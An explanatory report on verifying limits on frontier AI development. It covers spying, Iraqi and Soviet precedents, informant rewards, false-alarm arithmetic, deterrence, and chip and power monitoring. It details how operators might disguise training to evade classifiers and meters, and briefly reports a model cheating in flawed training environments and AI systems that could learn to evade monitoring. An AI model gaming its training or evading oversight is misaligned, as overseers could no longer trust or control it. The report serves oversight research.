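A government running a secret project would keep the group small and choose loyal people. If each of 20 people had a 0.1% chance of exposing the project, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 2%. Automation could also lower the risk of exposure, because a project that uses AI systems for research needs fewer human researchers. Baker and colleagues expect that such a project would still involve some people, including managers and the workers who build and maintain the data centres.

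Intercepted messages can show what a building is for or what its owners plan to do next. Access to a developer's computers can reveal more, since training logs and test results show how capable a model is. But a spy who can read the logs may also be able to copy the model's weights, so the developer has a strong reason to keep spies out.

Hiring and spending can also reveal a project. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and recruitment. He thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to advanced AI. An intelligence service could therefore watch for groups of them leaving their jobs at about the same time, although they might have left to join a start-up.

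Analysts can read research papers, job advertisements and published code without anyone's permission. Some people who break a research ban might publish their results, perhaps because they oppose the ban on principle. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could reveal AI systems outside human control, warns that developers and AI systems could learn to evade methods that everyone understands. The study also points out that keeping the methods secret would shut out the independent researchers who make this kind of monitoring useful.

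Public information helps only if somebody recognises its importance. DeepSeek was already known when it released its R1 model in January 2025, but senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them, according to a Cipher Brief report quoted in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

### Why software gives spies less to find

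An AI project has much less equipment for intelligence services to find than a nuclear or missile programme. Scher notes that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI with a notable physical footprint. A country that wants a nuclear weapon, by contrast, has to obtain uranium or plutonium and process it in specialised plants, and a country developing missiles eventually has to fly them.

He cites an estimate that developers created about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing power. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, a group trying to build a more advanced model would probably need more chips eventually, and would then be easier to detect.

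Scher also expects a ban to discourage most researchers. He guesses informally that effort on advanced AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 people if 30,000 had worked in the field. Intelligence services would have fewer people to watch, but those willing to risk prison might also be the least willing to inform on one another.

### Iraq before 1991

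In November 1990 American intelligence analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They thought so because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme, according to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the result of an official inquiry into US intelligence. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned from defectors and other sources that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium and had been "much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected".

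The inspection system had also missed it. According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, this was because the system had no measures for finding out whether a state was deceiving inspectors through undeclared work. According to another article in the bulletin, the press had speculated about secret activities for years, but there was no hard information. National governments held what little additional information there was.

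Even after losing the war, Iraq admitted its nuclear activities only in stages. Its declaration of 27 April 1991 listed 23 buildings at its main nuclear site but left out uranium plants elsewhere, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Governments then used overhead images to direct inspectors to an army barracks, where Iraqi officials obstructed them. After a high-level visit to Baghdad, Iraq declared its enrichment work on 7 July, but still did not admit that it wanted a nuclear weapon.

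Some tips were wrong. Inspectors searched one site for an underground reactor that could have made plutonium but found no underground facility of any kind, according to a UN document. They could correct the mistake because they had the right to visit the site. By the time they left Iraq in December 1998, they had a coherent picture of the nuclear programme and had dismantled it, according to an IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

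Finding nothing is weak evidence when the search would probably have missed a hidden programme, so an AI monitor should publish its estimated detection rate for small or hidden sites along with its results. Inspectors could end Iraq's weapons programme by destroying its equipment, but that might not stop an AI developer, who could copy a finished model's weights to another country before inspectors arrived.

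### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Twelve years later, American intelligence made the opposite mistake. In October 2002 most agencies judged, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme since 1991.

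The main evidence was a purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear experts, thought rockets were a more likely use, and the IAEA agreed that the tubes were not well suited to centrifuges. But the army's experts on conventional weapons thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident.

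The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq told investigators the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had reversed the burden of proof by demanding evidence that Iraq did not have banned weapons. Some treated contradictory evidence as further proof of concealment, so almost nothing could have changed their minds.

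The earlier failure contributed to this one, because analysts in 2002 worried about "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". They also cited reports that Iraq had reassembled scientists from its old nuclear programme. A monitor looking for suspicious hiring at AI companies could easily make the same mistake.

The claim that Iraq had biological weapons rested mainly on one human source, code-named Curveball, who the Commission says later proved to be a fabricator. Doubts about him began to emerge before October 2002. The Commission found that the Defense Department's human intelligence service had not tried to check his story. Serious doubts about him never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove unreliable claims from his upcoming speech to the United Nations.

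According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, inspectors had returned to Iraq before the war, and IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei reported that they had identified no prohibited nuclear activities. He also reported difficulty arranging private interviews with three people his staff had approached. Iraqis had reasons to fear speaking to foreigners that had nothing to do with hidden weapons, but someone who already assumed Iraq was hiding weapons could have taken the difficulty as confirmation.

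The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. But a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2005) argued that the public still could not tell whether policymakers should question analysts harder or the White House had already pushed them too hard. According to an Arms Control Association account, a Senate committee had also found that a presumption of concealment distorted the assessments.

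Analysts should have asked how likely each piece of evidence would have been if Iraq had no nuclear programme. Iraq had a good reason to buy the tubes for rockets, so the purchase was weak evidence of a nuclear programme. The same test would help people monitoring AI, but they will face more ambiguous purchases. Investigators could compare the tubes with a known rocket, whereas a chip used in a secret training run can be identical to one used in an ordinary cloud service.

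### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which outwardly developed medicines and vaccines.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a weapons accident, but some American scientists found the official explanation plausible, and outsiders had no right to inspect the site. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described a much larger biological weapons programme than Western governments had expected. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that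 military activity had caused the outbreak.

One well-placed insider revealed more about the programme than ten years of argument about the outbreak. But he came forward 17 years after the treaty opened for signature, whereas an AI developer can finish a training run in months.

This case is probably the closest of the three to AI, because Soviet laboratories could use much of their equipment for either medicine or weapons. But AI companies are usually much less isolated than Soviet military laboratories. Their staff change jobs, talk to researchers elsewhere and often live in countries with a free press. AI development would be more like the Soviet case if a government moved its best researchers into a military project.

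### Rewards and protection for insiders

Governments can encourage insiders to come forward by paying and protecting them. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has offered people who report financial crimes between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects. Scher says the SEC has paid them more than $2 billion, and suggests the scheme as a model for AI. Wasil and colleagues describe how three people exposed the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the informants received $83 million, or 20%.

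An AI regulator could copy this for companies that pay fines. A secret government project would not pay fines, so another government or an international body would have to offer a fixed reward. Informants might also need a way to leave the country, and Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum for them and their families.

Current laws mainly protect whistleblowers. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the largest models to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, but this protection covers only employees whose jobs involve managing serious safety risks. A data-centre technician who noticed an undeclared training run might not qualify, though other employment laws could help. SB 53 also requires the biggest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Neither SB 53 nor the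 directive offers informants a share of any fine.

These laws would do little for an employee in China who wanted to tell Washington about a secret project, or for an American who wanted to tell Beijing, since either could be prosecuted for espionage. An international agreement could reduce the risk by creating a legal channel for reporting violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, because an employer determined to hide something could block calls and messages. They also suggest letting employees see some of what their employer had declared, in confidence, so that they could spot false statements.

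Investigators would still have to check each report. The defector known as Curveball invented his story, and offers of money or asylum could attract others who do the same. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. The CIA already requires its staff to take polygraph tests, although Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

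### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate method can produce mostly false alarms when real violations are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monitor checks 5,000 buildings, five of which contain hidden AI data centres. Its method flags 90% of the hidden sites and 1% of the ordinary buildings. On average, it would flag 4.5 hidden sites and about 50 ordinary buildings, so only about 8% of the flagged buildings would be hidden sites.

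Odds make it easier to extend the calculation to a second source. Before the search, the odds that a given building contains a hidden site are 5 to 4,995, or 1 to 999. Real sites are flagged 90% of the time and innocent buildings 1% of the time, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 11. A second flag from an equally accurate source multiplies them by 90 again, to about 8 to 1, as long as the two sources' errors are independent.

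The next table shows what happens if the monitor acts only when both sources flag the same building.

| Sources | Real sites flagged | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Two independent sources | 4.05 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Two sources that share half their false alarms | 4.05 | 25 | 14% |
| Two reports from the same informant | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |

Requiring two independent sources removes almost all false alarms but roughly doubles the expected number of missed sites, from 0.5 to 0.95. If the sources share half their errors, the second source helps much less.

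Sources often share errors. An informant may describe a suspicious warehouse to two agencies that don't know they are talking to the same person. An analyst who has read the informant's report may mistake ordinary chillers in a satellite image for AI cooling equipment. The WMD Commission found a similar problem in the president's daily briefings, where repeated reports on one topic seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source. Analysts need to trace each report to its original source before combining them.

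Even a large number of flags would not settle whether any hidden sites exist. The monitor would expect 50 flags, give or take about 7, if there were no hidden sites, and an average of 54 or 55 if there were five. That difference is smaller than the variation expected by chance.

Whether an 8% chance that a flagged building is a hidden data centre is good enough depends on the response. An inspector with a right of entry could visit all of the roughly 54 flagged buildings and find four or five hidden data centres, which would be an excellent result. A government that bombed all the flagged buildings would hit about 50 that were not hidden data centres.

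### Deterrence by mutual observation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival states rely on intelligence to decide when to sabotage one another's AI projects, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If one state seemed close to using it to dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying.

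The response would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power expects the other to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival had attacked anyone, so it would need to know what the rival was doing.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in AI Frontiers that states cannot reliably monitor one another's AI progress. He says chips and data centres are poor measures of it because a new algorithm can matter as much as hardware. He also thinks a breakthrough could happen too quickly for spies to report it, and that the work may be spread over too many laboratories for them to follow. Spying could also raise tensions, he argues, because a rival cannot easily tell whether the spies want to monitor its progress or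 steal its technology.

Arnold gives the example of China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud service. If American officials mistook this for a superintelligence project, they might attack it and provoke retaliation. If they missed a real project, China could gain a decisive lead. Each side might also attack early because it feared the other was about to.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. They say that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging states to discuss their limits, start with milder responses and gradually accept inspections. They expect a fully automated AI research programme to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond.

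They are right that governments would spy on one another and might consider sabotage even without MAIM, but this answers only part of Arnold's objection. A government that planned to attack a particular kind of project would still have to recognise one, and the false-alarm calculation shows how hard that could be. Inspections would help a great deal, but states would have to agree to them first.

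David Abecassis raises this problem in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later, and that a threat can work even when its exact threshold is unclear. They point out that American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without specifying how destructive, and that nobody has yet taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack.

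That comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a power grid failure, while a rival could automate its research gradually without clearly crossing the line on any single day. Abecassis therefore proposes limits on advanced chip production or on concentrations of computing power, because outsiders can observe both earlier. He accepts that these limits would delay some of AI's benefits.

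MAIM also depends partly on poor security. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax", which makes it easier for states to spy on them and sabotage their work. Developers have strong reasons to fix this, if only to protect their weights from theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Better security would also make it harder for spies to tell which data centres were worth attacking.

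## Checking what a known data centre is computing

Inspectors who can enter a data centre still have to find out what its chips are doing, because a chip looks the same from the outside whether it is training a model or running one. If an operator says that its 10,000 chips are only answering customers' questions, the inspectors need a way to rule out a forbidden training run.

Training and inference differ physically. In both, a model makes one forward pass through its parameters for every token it processes. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. It then writes the updated values into memory. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as inference.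 Chips that train a model together also pause about once a second to exchange results. A monitor could try to measure these differences, or it could make the chips record their work.

### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme based on records, which later proposals still draw on. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It works in four steps:

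1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the weights in its memory. The operator stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it, a short string computed from the data that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and the weights at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
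4. For each hash, the operator has to produce the training run that led to those weights, and inspectors rerun parts of it to check.

If the operator can't explain a snapshot, or can explain it only with a run that broke the rules, the inspectors have found a violation.

Inspectors can check a sample of the chips, because a large run leaves snapshots on most of the chips it uses. Suppose an operator owns 1,000 chips and secretly uses 100 of them for a month. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the 100 will have saved at least one. A randomly chosen chip has a 9.5% chance of holding evidence, and inspecting 24 chips gives a 90% chance of finding some. If the run used only ten of the 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 240 for the same chance.

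For a run that lasts as long as the inspection period, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect is

*s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*(1 − e^(−*fT*)))

Here *p* is the detection rate the inspectors want, *q* is the share of chips in the forbidden run, *f* is the number of snapshots per chip per day and *T* is the number of days. Training is legal until it reaches the limit, so only snapshots taken after that point are evidence of a violation. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs that reach about twice the limit.

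The table applies the full formula to an operator who spends a year on the illegal half of such a run. Like Shavit, it assumes that H100s run at full speed. If they ran slower, the operator would need more of them, which would make the run easier to catch.

| Legal limit | Inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year for the world stock of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 75 | 15,000 |
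| 10^25 FLOP | 760 | 150,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 7,600 | 1.5 million |

The last column matters if a government could spread one run across chips from many companies. Cutting the limit to a tenth multiplies the number of inspections by ten, so random inspection suits a high limit much better than one as low as MIRI's.

Shavit's scheme covers only the chips an operator lets the monitor watch. Some chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit would exempt a share of these chips until inspectors can reliably tell such work from AI training. Many chips already sold lack the security features the scheme needs.

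### Rerunning the declared training

Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would rerun short segments. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the operator has faked 50 of them. Rerunning 45 at random would give inspectors a 90% chance of including a fake, using 4.5% of the original compute. If the operator had faked only five, inspectors would have to rerun about 370 for the same chance.

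In 2023, inspectors could not replay a training run exactly, because tiny differences in how the hardware did its arithmetic made two repetitions gradually drift apart. They had to accept an approximate match, which left room for cheating. Developers have since removed the drift, at least for smaller models. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), the company Gensyn released a model with its training data, its intermediate weights and software that lets outsiders replay any step on ordinary hardware with identical results. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports an exact replay of 300 steps of training on a model with 14 billion parameters. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma combined quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replays, and tested the method on models of up to 2 billion parameters.

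These results make honest developers much easier to check. A dishonest developer might still write a false transcript that ends at the right weights, and researchers have already fooled early versions of this kind of proof. Shavit warns that a government might spend more on a convincing fake than on the original run.

One defence is to make the operator commit to its data and settings before training begins, when nobody can know what the snapshots will contain. But it is unclear how to do this for reinforcement learning, which developers now use a lot in post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so it produces much of its training data during training. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

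### Six layers, and which of them exist

A perfect replay proves that the declared run took place, but the chips could also have done something else. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of checks, three that depend on equipment and three that depend on people. Each layer is designed to catch violations on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved software and records its work | Some features are common, but nobody has proved them against a hostile state |
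| Network taps | Devices intercept traffic between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Mostly designs |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place, and trusted chips rerun the declared work | Laboratory tests of sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
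| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence themselves | Already in use |

Features built into the chip could give the most detailed view of its work. Secure boot lets a chip start only with software that its maker has signed. Confidential computing encrypts data while the chip works on it and can prove to an outsider which program is running. Shavit notes a precedent for using chips to enforce rules, in which Nvidia once used signed software to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

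According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs that use several chips, while the largest training runs use thousands. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can also break most of its protections, so inspectors would still have to check the chips for damage. And a government may not trust a chip designed by a company from a rival country.

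*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They expect new on-chip controls to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Equipment outside the chip can be simpler, and the two sides could build it together. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might produce and install it in as little as several months, but say the cost and difficulty of doing this on a large scale are unknown.

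The traffic recorder in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is one such device. It would hash and timestamp the data. If the monitor later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the hashes.

A monitor can use sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre has done, then check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. The value of this check depends on how accurate the estimate is. In 100 days, 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the monitor could estimate this only to within 5%, the operator could hide a run of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than MIRI's draft treaty would allow, within the margin of error.

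### Measuring power and activity

Sensors may also be able to recognise training directly. Researchers tested this in four studies in 2026, at distances ranging from the chip to the meter for the whole building.

Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included training, chatbots, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a program that uses the readings to tell training from other work, was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

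They then spent five rounds disguising training and teaching the classifier to detect the disguises. The hardest cases came from evaders who had studied how the classifier worked. It detected between 43% and 87% of this training when the disguise was new to it, and all of it after being trained on examples. When disguised training ran on several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, even when the disguise was new. That is encouraging because large training runs need many chips, but the tests used no more than eight at a time.

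The accuracy is of little use if the operator can falsify the readings, which normally pass through software it controls. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need tamper-resistant readings, signed messages to the monitor and protection for the monitoring software.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip, so they did not have to rely on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. The most useful signal was the update at the end of each training step, because the chip is then waiting for its memory and draws noticeably less power.

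Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, testing the classifier on each one after training it on the other three. It caught three disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth in 48% to 88% of recordings, depending on the model, and adding a rule that checked for the update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The main drawback is that the monitor would have to fit a probe to the chip's cables and probably keep someone on site to guard the equipment.

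Each of these classifiers needs examples of training, and an operator may invent a disguise that nobody has recorded. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead taught a program what permitted work looks like on one H200 and had it flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training that were not in its examples. When he hid 188 short bursts of training among permitted work, the program detected them all, with a median delay of three seconds.

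The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if 10,000 chips each raised false alarms that often, the monitor would receive more than 1,000 an hour. The monitor would have to combine readings from many chips before sending anyone to look.

The reference recordings are another weak point. If the operator corrupts them as the monitor makes them, the program can miss hidden training without raising false alarms that would warn the monitor. The monitor can catch some of this corruption by running known training and checking that the program flags it. In one of Kimpson's tests, a working program flagged all the known training and a faulty one flagged 0.17%. But he also found a form of corruption that this check would miss.

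A meter on the building's power supply would be far easier to install than thousands of probes. During training, power use rises and falls roughly once a second as chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this pattern in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using a method that tracks the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter would need to take only two readings a second.

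They also tested eight ways of hiding training, and only extreme forms of one of them worked well. The more successful form hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the monitor caught 87% of these runs. In a small experiment, this form made training need 93% more compute to reach the same quality. Another form required 267% more compute, and the monitor caught every run that used it within six hours.

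An extra 93% would be expensive for a company. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 56,000 H100s instead of 29,000, which would add roughly $1 billion in hardware at $40,000 per chip. A government determined to get ahead of its rivals might pay that. Waiting longer wouldn't reliably catch the remaining runs. Of the 200 runs that used the more successful disguise, 25 produced so little evidence that the test would probably never have flagged them.

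All the power readings in this study came from a simulation of a data centre, and the extra compute came from training a model with only 30 million parameters. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the method raised three false alarms. At that rate, a monitor watching 1,000 data centres would get one or two a day, which inspectors could handle. A real data centre could produce more, because some permitted work and the power controllers in some chips also have a regular rhythm. Equipment that smooths a site's demand to protect the electricity grid could also hide the signal, unless the monitor put its meter between that equipment and the chips.

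None of the four studies measured a whole working data centre. Most of them come from people who have proposed this kind of monitoring. Rahman works at MIRI, and Baker and Kulp helped to write the six-layer report. That is no reason to doubt the measurements, but researchers who expect the methods to fail should test them too, which is easier because Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings. The results so far give good reason to think a monitor could recognise ordinary training on chips it can measure, but they are much weaker evidence that it could catch a government that had years to plan how to disguise its training.

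### Why recognising training isn't enough

An alarm from a power meter would show that a data centre was probably training a model, but not what the model was for. Shavit notes that training for public benefit and training for crime can use the same hardware and differ only in code and data. Training a model to design medicines could produce the same power readings as training one to break into hospital computers.

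Under a ban on all training at a site, the monitor would only need to detect training. But most proposals allow small runs, or large ones with a licence, so the monitor would also need to know how big the run was. Kimpson and colleagues say their method would react to permitted training too, and that total energy use puts only a weak limit on how much computing a determined operator has done.

A system that only detects training would also miss dangerous inference, such as a criminal group running thousands of copies of a stolen hacking model. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference because it uses inference to generate attempts at a task. The experiments mostly tested more conventional training, so their accuracy may not hold for reinforcement learning.

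To judge the danger, a monitor needs the kind of information in Shavit's transcripts. These would show the total compute, how much of the training was reinforcement learning and whether the data included material on attacking computers. They would also contain the weights, so the monitor could test the finished model. In the earlier example of a security firm with a modest model, a power meter would show two months of training on 100 chips. The transcript would show that the firm had trained the model on hacking exercises, and a test would show how well it could hack.

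### Inspecting without exposing secrets

A transcript contains almost everything a competitor would want to steal. Military systems are even more sensitive, because the training data might reveal what a country's spies have collected or how its weapons choose targets. A government may therefore refuse an inspection even if it has broken no rules.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a similar problem through "managed access". Any member can request an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspected state can't simply refuse, but it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances, and let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter rather than all of them. If it keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show by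 other means that the item is unrelated to chemical weapons. No member requested a challenge inspection like this in the convention's first 25 years, so governments have rehearsed managed access but never relied on it in a real dispute of this kind.

Some of this would work in a data centre. Shavit suggests that operators could remove the storage drives from selected servers and send the chips to a neutral site, so that inspectors never enter the building. But covering things up works for chemical weapons because inspectors can look for a banned chemical without reading the company's files. The evidence in an AI inspection is the data, code and weights, and if an operator hides them, inspectors can examine little except the hardware and its power use.

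Harack and colleagues propose that rival states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre to examine the files for them. A check would go as follows:

1. While the operator's chips work, approved equipment produces hashes of the data, code and weights.
2. The operator later sends the files to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes, so the operator can't substitute a harmless model.
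4. The monitor supplies its own secret tests, and the computers run them on the files.
5. Both sides receive the result, such as "below the compute limit", but neither sees the other's data.

This is like a chemical test that shows only whether a banned substance is present. The hashes could come from confidential computing in the chips or from devices on the network, and using both would keep the check working if one failed.

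Hashing is a mature technology, and some leading chips already have confidential computing. The neutral data centre doesn't exist, and Harack and colleagues say that planning how to build one securely still requires research. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but warn that hostile operators can probably get round the equipment until engineers solve many problems.

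The tests could leak secrets. A monitor might describe a test as measuring hacking skill when it also reveals something about the training data, so the operator would want to inspect it first. But the monitor would want to keep the test secret so that the operator couldn't prepare for it. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to prove that a secret test does only what its author says, but accept that these may never be perfect. A neutral data centre would also be a target for intelligence services, because it would hold some of the most valuable models in the world, at least briefly.

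Power readings avoid most of this risk because they don't include a model's contents, but some risk remains. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and weights, and other leaks to reconstruct users' text. A slow meter on the whole building should reveal much less than a fast probe on each chip, which is another reason to start with the meter.

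Military data centres would probably be the last to open to inspectors, who might see cutting-edge weapons or other equipment unrelated to the agreement. Encryption cannot hide physical objects. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI facilities away from such equipment, which they could start doing before agreeing on any inspections.

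## Inspecting laboratories and testing their models

Inspectors at a data centre can find out how much training a developer has done, but they have to go to the laboratory to learn what the model can do and how staff use it. Much of the evidence there is in internal documents, message threads and the memories of the people who built the model. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside the companies, and several governments now require developers to report on their models. Outsiders can see more than they could a year earlier, but the companies still choose most of what an assessor sees.

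### What there is to inspect

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested more than 30 advanced models between November 2023 and December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, is a private evaluator that studies how people could lose control of AI. The table compares what an inspector could examine with what bodies like these see now.

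| Evidence | What it would show | What outsiders see now |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Size and purpose of the next run | In the EU, notice that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded cheating or taught dangerous skills | Selected records at OpenAI |
| Internal use of unreleased models | What the newest model does for staff | Summaries, and a METR assessment of Anthropic |
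| Incident logs | How often models break their limits | Investigations after known break-ins |
| Staff | What the documents leave out | Mostly pre-approved employees at OpenAI |
| The model itself | What it can do | Tests by invited evaluators |

Training records can explain behaviour that tests of the finished model can only detect. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's researchers discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after noticing unwanted behaviour. A later internal review found problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, the practice tasks it learns from. Some were set up wrongly, and some allowed the model to cheat. An outsider with access only to the finished model could have spent months looking for the cause.

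Records are of little use without somebody to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

### Models that stay inside the company

AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The companies may never release some of these models. Governments and independent researchers therefore risk learning late what AI can do.

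According to HotNews.ro, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that an unreleased version of Claude had helped him prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for 167 years. Whether or not other mathematicians accept the proof, a monitor that tested only public models would have first learned of this ability from his announcement. A model newly able to break into computers could also be kept private, and its developer would have less reason to announce the ability.

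Much internal use of AI models goes into building the next one. According to figures Inc. Russia takes from AISI's letter, Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from half a day's worth at the start of the year. Neither company reported that AI was developing new models entirely by itself. The companies made these measurements themselves, which is a good reason for outsiders to repeat them. METR's assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic, published in November, alarmed some people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

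AISI plans to propose voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models and for openness about automated research. Until companies adopt these or similar standards, outsiders often can't check whether developers keep to the danger levels they set themselves.

### What developers must report by law

Three laws set deadlines and fines. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

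| Law | Who must report | What, and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold; serious incidents "without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
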